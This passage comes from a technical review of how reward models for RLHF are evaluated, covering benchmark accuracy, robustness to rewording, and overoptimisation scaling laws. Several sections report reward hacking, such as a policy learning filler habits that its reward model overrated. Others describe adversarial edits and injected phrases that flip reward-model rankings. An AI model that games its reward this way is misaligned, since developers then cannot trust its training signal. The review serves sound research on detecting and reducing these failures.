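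These results also complicate the advice about matching the reward model to the policy. A reward model based on InternLM2, from an unrelated family, improved the policy by 26 points, while Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve it at all. The training method may explain why these results differ from those with PPO. The reward models here scored only the original model's responses, not the new kinds of response that a policy produces as PPO changes it.

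Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a more artificial test. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the "true" reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then measured how much of the possible gain in true reward a policy achieved when optimised against a copy. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

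Their analysis also shows what accuracy would mean in an ideal case. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then accuracy $a$ determines how much of any increase in score is real, on average:

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If a reward model's errors were simple noise, only about 10% of the gain would be real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. In the experiments, reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results, so their errors can't have been simple noise of this kind, and a developer can't judge a reward model by its accuracy alone.

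Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help either, which is some evidence against the worry that benchmarks fail because other models wrote the responses. However, all ten reward models came from the same base model and differed only in random label noise, so the experiment could not have detected the mismatch that RewardBench 2 later found.

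### Right for the wrong reason

When a reward model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can also check whether it chose the right response for a good reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and offers advice in a list, while response B lectures the user on the physiology of anxiety. An AI judge correctly prefers A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan, which the researchers call spurious correctness. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write lists without learning to be sympathetic.

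They compared two judges that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B:

| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with the wrong reason | 40.0% | 59.0% |
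| Policy's performance during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so nobody could have spotted the failure from the scores alone.

The team then calculated how often a judge was right for the right reason. RRM-32B gave the correct verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and 41% of those verdicts were correct for the right reason, which is 30.6% of all pairs. Across the judges the team used for training, this measure had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's final performance, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

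The contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published results give correlations with training results of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for being right for the right reason. Checking the reasons still predicts training results better, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. The check may mainly help by catching an occasional judge like RRM-32B, which has a problem that its accuracy doesn't reveal.

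The right reason for a verdict is also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, using annotators' comments for HelpSteer3 but only the correct verdict for the other two benchmarks. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the reference. Its decisions agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases, but a judge could still lose marks for sound reasons that differ from the reference.

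Training Qwen3-14B as a judge to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reason were right cut that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 61.7 across eight evaluations, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. An ordinary reward model gives no reasons, so this check on reasons can't be used on it directly.

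### When the better response depends on the user

All of these benchmarks assume that one response is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the better response depends on who is asking. Each question came with criteria for what that user wanted, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. People rated how well each response met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were about 4.9 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second.

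Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best result in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored between 67% and 72%.

The researchers present this as a failure to personalise, although the models saw nothing about the user in the main test. If the responses had differed only in how well they suited one person, no model could have scored above 50%. The higher scores suggest that the preferred responses were also better in general. Human ratings support this, with helpfulness averaging about 4.9 for the preferred responses and 4.4 for the others. The more relevant finding is that adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

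Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark strongly predicts how well a trained policy will serve individual users. Their evidence comes from six reward models, which gave rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. These are higher than the correlations for two older personalised benchmarks, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance.

### Correct answers or human votes

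Benchmarks with objectively correct answers avoid disagreement largely by leaving out contested cases. The RewardBench 2 team discarded about 30% of the items for its factuality set because its two AI judges disagreed on them. It also left several categories out of the safety set, including subjective questions and unclear requests. These exclusions make a high score achievable and easy to interpret. But the score doesn't measure how a reward model handles pairs that divide people, where reward models often score one response much higher than the other. The Ties set only partly fills this gap, since people who prefer opposite responses are not indifferent between them.

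Benchmarks built on human votes keep most of the contested cases. Frick and colleagues' set has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people and leaves out only the ties. The best reward model they tested matched 66.6% of the votes, and the best panel of AI judges matched 68.6%. The set has no repeated votes on the same pair, so nobody knows how close these figures are to the highest agreement a model could reach.

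Votes also reflect the voters' biases, such as the preference for headings and lists that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on RewardBench 2 (92.0% against 90.1%) but much less accurate on the votes (62.7% against 69.8%). The votes alone don't show whether the newer model is worse at judging what people like or better at spotting when a popular response is wrong.

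Benchmarks best predict the kind of success they resemble. Arena votes predicted Arena ratings, and RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results on tasks that mostly have correct answers. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for style, the votes predicted them slightly less well, while the tests with correct answers predicted them as well as before.

A developer can use a benchmark with correct answers to rule out poor reward models with little effort. To choose among the rest, the developer needs fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses, with several annotators per pair, to count clear errors separately from pairs on which annotators disagree. Even then, the PPO results suggest trying the best remaining models in a short training run.

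## Testing whether changes of wording flip the ranking

A reward model can do well on a benchmark partly because it has learned how the benchmark's correct responses happen to be written. To check for this, researchers change both responses in a pair in ways that shouldn't affect which is better, and count how often the model's ranking flips. Some tests change the prompt as well, or only the prompt.

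The test uses the ranking rather than raw scores because a change that preserves a response's meaning can still affect its quality. Putting ten quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a lower score is fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher. Raw scores are also hard to compare when the prompt changes, since their level is arbitrary for each prompt.

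A test that makes the same change to both responses can miss a reward model's bias toward particular wording. Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points to any response that ends with "I hope this helps". Adding the phrase to both responses raises their scores equally, so the ranking never flips and the test misses the problem, but a policy trained with this reward model would learn to end every response that way.

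### Twenty-eight changes to the same pairs

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench. They tested ten of RewardBench's leading models from late 2024, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven of the models output a score, and the other three were AI judges.

Some of the changes imitate everyday variation. In one paraphrase, a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean becomes a request to identify two that inhabit the sea, and the answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin". Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one, which doesn't affect what either program does.

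The table shows accuracy before and after six of the changes. The starting figures differ because each change applies to a different set of pairs.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-70B (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web address added | 92% → 89% | 89% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
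| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced with identical-looking ones | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths problems | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong response always puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could rank every pair correctly without checking any maths. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the first Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. The model had therefore relied partly on the format, but not entirely, or its accuracy would have fallen close to zero. InternLM2's model was unaffected, which suggests that the shortcut was avoidable.

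The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a few by hand. In some RewardBench pairs, the two responses differ in subtle ways that a paraphrase could erase, so some apparent errors may come from pairs in which the originally better response was no longer better.

A fall in accuracy understates how many rankings flip. If 10% of pairs flip from right to wrong and 6% flip from wrong to right, 16% of the rankings have changed, but accuracy falls by only 4 points. Adding a random Twitter handle raised the accuracy of one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 80%. The handle contains no information about which response is better, so the improvement is also a sign of instability.

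The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes of wording.

### Training paraphrases to receive similar scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual responses, so the loss compares the model's score with a human rating $s$ and adds a penalty for any difference between the response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$:

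$$\text{loss} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The loss includes the squared difference between the model's scores for a response and its paraphrase, multiplied by $\alpha$, which is mostly set to 10. Suppose people rated a response 3, and the model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase 2.6. The error on the original adds 0.04 to the loss, while the difference between the two versions adds 3.6. The model can therefore reduce the loss much more by making its scores consistent than by matching the rating more closely.

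The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Category | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: with penalty | Changed pairs: standard | Changed pairs: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

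The penalty roughly halved the fall in accuracy for both kinds of chat, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs, and its accuracy fell less only because it started lower. The researchers suggest that it did worse on safety because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples.

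Most of the benefit came on changes that the model had never seen in training. On difficult chat, the average fall from these changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the fall from paraphrasing, which the model had seen, shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4.

The more robust reward model was also somewhat more useful for alignment. Wu and colleagues used each model to choose the best of 64 responses and, in a separate test, trained a policy to imitate the chosen responses. An AI judge preferred the results from the more robust model in up to 59% of cases. In comparisons of responses of nearly equal length, the judge preferred them 52 to 58% of the time, on samples of 100 to 250 pairs. The lower end of that range is indistinguishable from a tie. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

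A model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty for differences. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore also trained their model to score responses differently when they differ in ways that matter. They used a language model to make responses better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and labelled the better version as preferred. They also placed pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. For example, two answers about the capital of France are equally useless to someone asking how to change a tyre, so the longer one shouldn't score higher. They report better results on reWordBench and, unlike Wu and colleagues, higher accuracy on the original RewardBench.

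### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) reworded the prompts and kept the responses the same. Each of their 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to suit one of the responses. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents and another from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt has three phrasings.

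Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the intended response above one of the others. Consistency is the share of prompts for which the model ranks all four responses in the same order under all three phrasings. This is a strict standard, because swapping the third- and fourth-ranked responses counts as a failure even if the top-ranked response stays the same.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
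|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs a score | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking the whole list | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking the whole list | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking the whole list | 58.2% | 1.6% |
| Two policies trained with DPO | 54.5–55.4% | 55.9–58.8% |
| Ranking at random | 50% | 0.2% |

The policies trained with DPO, which can also be used to score responses, were about as consistent as the most accurate scoring model but not much more accurate than guessing. A model whose scores depend little on the prompt could get a similar result. For example, a model that always ranked longer responses higher would be perfectly consistent, but its accuracy would be exactly 50%, because each response is the right one for one of the four prompts. High consistency is therefore reassuring only when accuracy is also high.

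The AI judges that ranked whole lists had the opposite problem. The largest was almost as accurate as the best scoring model but rarely gave the same order three times. Wording may not be the only cause, because the judges saw the responses in random order and language models can favour certain positions in a list. Language models also generated the prompts and responses. Zhou and Li filtered the paraphrases with an automatic similarity measure and checked only a fifth of the items by hand, so some paraphrases may not fully preserve the original preference.

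An AI judge's rankings can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a judge compare four language models under five paraphrases of the same instructions. On a task with objectively correct answers, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between paraphrases.

### Searching for a change that flips the ranking

reWordBench applies a fixed list of changes to every pair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a more demanding definition. A reward model is unstable on a pair if it ranks the pair correctly and there is at least one change that reverses its ranking while preserving the responses' content and people's preference between them. One successful change is enough, so the researchers could search for it.

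In the paraphrase test, the researchers found the five words or word pieces in each response that most affected the score. GPT-4o rewrote the text at those points, and the process repeated up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking flipped. In a second test, the researchers added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five such pairs of phrases.

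The paraphrase search flipped 41% of the HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, had ranked correctly, and the added phrases flipped 36%. For Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, the paraphrase search flipped 53% and the added phrases flipped 76%.

People's preferences probably wouldn't always survive these changes. In one of the paper's examples, a careful reply to someone who drinks to feel better turns into one that begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice is the same, but the tone is much worse for the situation. A reader could also reasonably mark down a response containing a warning that it may be misleading. The harm ratings of the two reactor prompts showed that people are sensitive to wording too, so these flip rates probably overestimate model error.

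The researchers also looked for the cause inside the reward model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on comparison data, to break the model's internal activations into 16,384 features. They call a feature unstable if changing the wording causes a large average shift in the difference between the two responses on that feature.

A small classifier using these features distinguished flipped paraphrases from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one using the raw activations. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting, because it compared flipped pairs only with unaltered ones, so the result doesn't prove that the features cause the flips. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

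The researchers then tried two ways to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. One suppresses the 200 features that the changes increased most. The other learns a correction from all the features and adds it to the score. The table shows the results for the Skywork model on the HH-RLHF pairs.

| Test and repair | Flipped pairs restored | Original pairs still correct | Change on RewardBench 2, in points |
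|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, suppression | 29.5% | 85.8% | −5.6 |
| Paraphrase, learned correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | +0.1 |
| Added phrases, suppression | 25.2% | 83.9% | −5.7 |
| Added phrases, learned correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | −0.6 |

The learned correction worked well against added phrases, and still restored 68.7% of pairs when the phrases were new to it. Neither repair did much against paraphrases. In a control on another reward model, suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs, almost the same as the 35.4% for the selected features. One likely reason is that the search stopped as soon as a ranking flipped, which would leave the two scores in many pairs so close that almost any disturbance could flip the ranking back.

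### Do crafted changes exaggerate the problem?

A critic could reasonably conclude that the worst results come from inputs that a reward model will never receive. Users don't write "# bad" after every line of a correct program, and nobody picks words by how much they affect a reward model's score. In reWordBench, stray web addresses and typos usually lowered ranking accuracy far less than the misleading changes did.

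In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models on chat comparisons with ten everyday changes. They measured whether a model's average confidence in the better response fell, which can happen without any ranking flipping. Typos in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 11 models. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms did so for 20, and translating the responses for 22. Everyday changes can therefore matter, especially changes to the responses, which are the part a policy controls.

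Zang and colleagues also used ten of the models to train policies with PPO, once under normal conditions and once with altered prompts and response styles. The more a reward model's confidence fell in the test, the worse the policy trained under altered conditions did against the normally trained one (rank correlation −0.88). However, the researchers had chosen five robust models and five fragile ones, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and the training used the same kinds of change as the test.

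The main reply to the critic is that optimisation searches for weaknesses, including wordings a person would be unlikely to write. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this deliberately by training a policy to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. It then uses these responses to retrain the reward model that overrated them.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, searched for edits that would make a reward model score a rejected response above the chosen one. They edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, keeping the edits that raised the score most. Swapping in words that fit the context succeeded for 99.3% of the rejected responses. Training the reward model to score paraphrases alike, much as Wu and colleagues had done, lowered this only to 98.7%. Training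 on several other kinds of altered text cut the success rate of simple edits, such as typos and repeated words, from 93.3% to 62.7%, but word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

These searches also overstate what a policy would do. They can make hundreds of edits tailored to a single response, whereas a policy has to learn habits that raise its reward across many prompts, and the KL penalty discourages it from writing strange text. A reward model's general preference for boxed answers or reassuring phrases is therefore probably a greater danger than a ranking that only one odd string of words can flip.

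Tamber and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results suggest that making reward models more robust helps modestly. They trained policies with the ordinary reward model and with the more robust ones. An AI judge preferred the policies from the robust models in about 46% of comparisons and those from the ordinary model in 39 to 43%, with the rest tied. The policies from the robust models also tended to stay closer to their starting point.

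## Testing what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward

Choosing the response with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors in the response's favour.

Suppose, as in the ideal case that Wen, Lou and colleagues analysed, that a score is true quality plus independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. With 1,000 responses, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The score rises about twice as much as quality, but choosing from more responses still produces better ones on average.

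Quality can fall if the reward model's errors are largest on unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model may score extremely long answers highest, even though readers don't want them. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human annotators would take a great many comparisons at every stage of training. To avoid this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model instead of annotators, as Coste and colleagues later did. The gold model, which came from InstructGPT and had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They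 then optimised policies against these models and checked the results with the gold model.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a 12-million-parameter reward model chose as the number of responses to choose from grew.

| Responses to choose from | Chosen response | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
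| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was among the first ten responses, but the small model scored a worse one highest once there were 30 to choose from. The gold model also made a mistake when it scored the pothole above the sponge.

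Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ determines how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a test up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

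### Finding the peak of the curve

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 (invented values). The curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, which gives $d = a/(2b) = 2$. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
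| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 responses already give 90% of the maximum gain, so a developer loses little by stopping well before the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so a developer can't use best-of-n to find a safe KL limit for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when the team compared them at the same score from the small reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

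### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models delayed and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ fell steadily as the models grew. A larger policy didn't change the peak much. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though it gained less because it started from a higher level.

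More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over 8,000 was much better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

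$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

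Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies adding only about 0.7 to it.

In the experiments, the highest gold score did grow roughly as the square root of $\log M$, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses but didn't train a policy, so their KL figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

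Neither study can detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller ones, a limitation that also applies to Coste and colleagues' ensemble tests. Both studies also leave out the gap between annotators' labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues describe as a further source of overoptimisation. Quality as judged by people could therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest.

### When the KL penalty doesn't help

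In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a worse case, in which the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

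Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a response that the reward model wrongly scores at 1,000, while ordinary responses score around 0. A new policy writes that response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by 10, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08. Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores another response at a million, and the starting policy writes it with a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes this response once in 100,000 times also gains 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence more than 500 times smaller. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than before.

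This doesn't work with light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, because extreme scores are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also found nothing dangerous when they searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. By their figures, using the best string 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL divergence of about 13.

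This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is not the usual failure in RLHF, but the test covered only two older models. Light-tailed scores also don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues accept that errors are probably not independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on long responses.

One possible remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises very large increases in a response's probability more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails. A simpler solution is to cap the reward.

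### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. If a policy's responses to a prompt score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the reward model may have ranked them perfectly, but the policy will barely change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the bound.

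The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, again using a larger reward model as the truth. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All the models used the same overall scale, so the variance reflects how far apart each one scores the policy's own responses.

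| Reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. One of the trained reward models did better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts, but the advantage didn't last. True quality levelled off sooner with the trained models and sometimes fell.

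After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for a measure combining variance with accuracy. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but this depends on a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow. High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

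The variance depends on which responses the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. In best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts gains from reinforcement learning much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on the policy's own responses to its training prompts.

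### Overoptimisation in a 2026 model

Newer policies still overoptimise reward models trained on human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on counselling and short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' annotations, and the short-story reward model from readers' preferences. In both tasks, the reward rose throughout training, while scores on a separate benchmark peaked and then fell.

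The policy had picked up habits that the reward models scored highly. About 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end, 59% of its reasoning about stories named the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1% at the start.

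To counter this, the researchers had a second language model read 32 recent responses every five training steps and look for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to score highly. The second model could add one penalty at a time, and an AI judge then took half a point off a response for each penalty that applied. The table shows the benchmark scores.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
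|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties made the decline much smaller but didn't stop it completely. Some of the benefit in counselling comes from a part of the benchmark that marks down repetitive phrases, which is close to what the penalties target. The penalised policy also did better on the other four parts, including clinical accuracy, though by a smaller margin.

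### Fresh comparisons, round after round

Iterated RLHF is another way to address overoptimisation. Annotators compare the latest policy's responses, the team retrains the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of splitting optimisation into rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ don't change, its final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$.

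*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds with a gold model as the annotator. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even far from the starting policy, but some overoptimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

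The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds and restarting the policy from its original version. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation. But restarting also throws away whatever the policy had learned. The models were very small, with at most 410 million parameters in the policy and 160 million in the reward model, so the number of useful rounds may be different for larger ones.

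Baldo and colleagues had less success with retraining. They supplemented the reward model's original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy overoptimised it again, mostly through different habits. However, the researchers chose the winners of the new pairs automatically, without human judgement, from responses that the old reward model scored highly and the AI judge had not penalised. Any other error in the old reward model could therefore pass into the new one, and the result doesn't show that fresh human comparisons would have failed.

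The best evidence from a real product comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators compared responses in recent conversations, and the team updated its reward models before training the next version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased how much people used the product.

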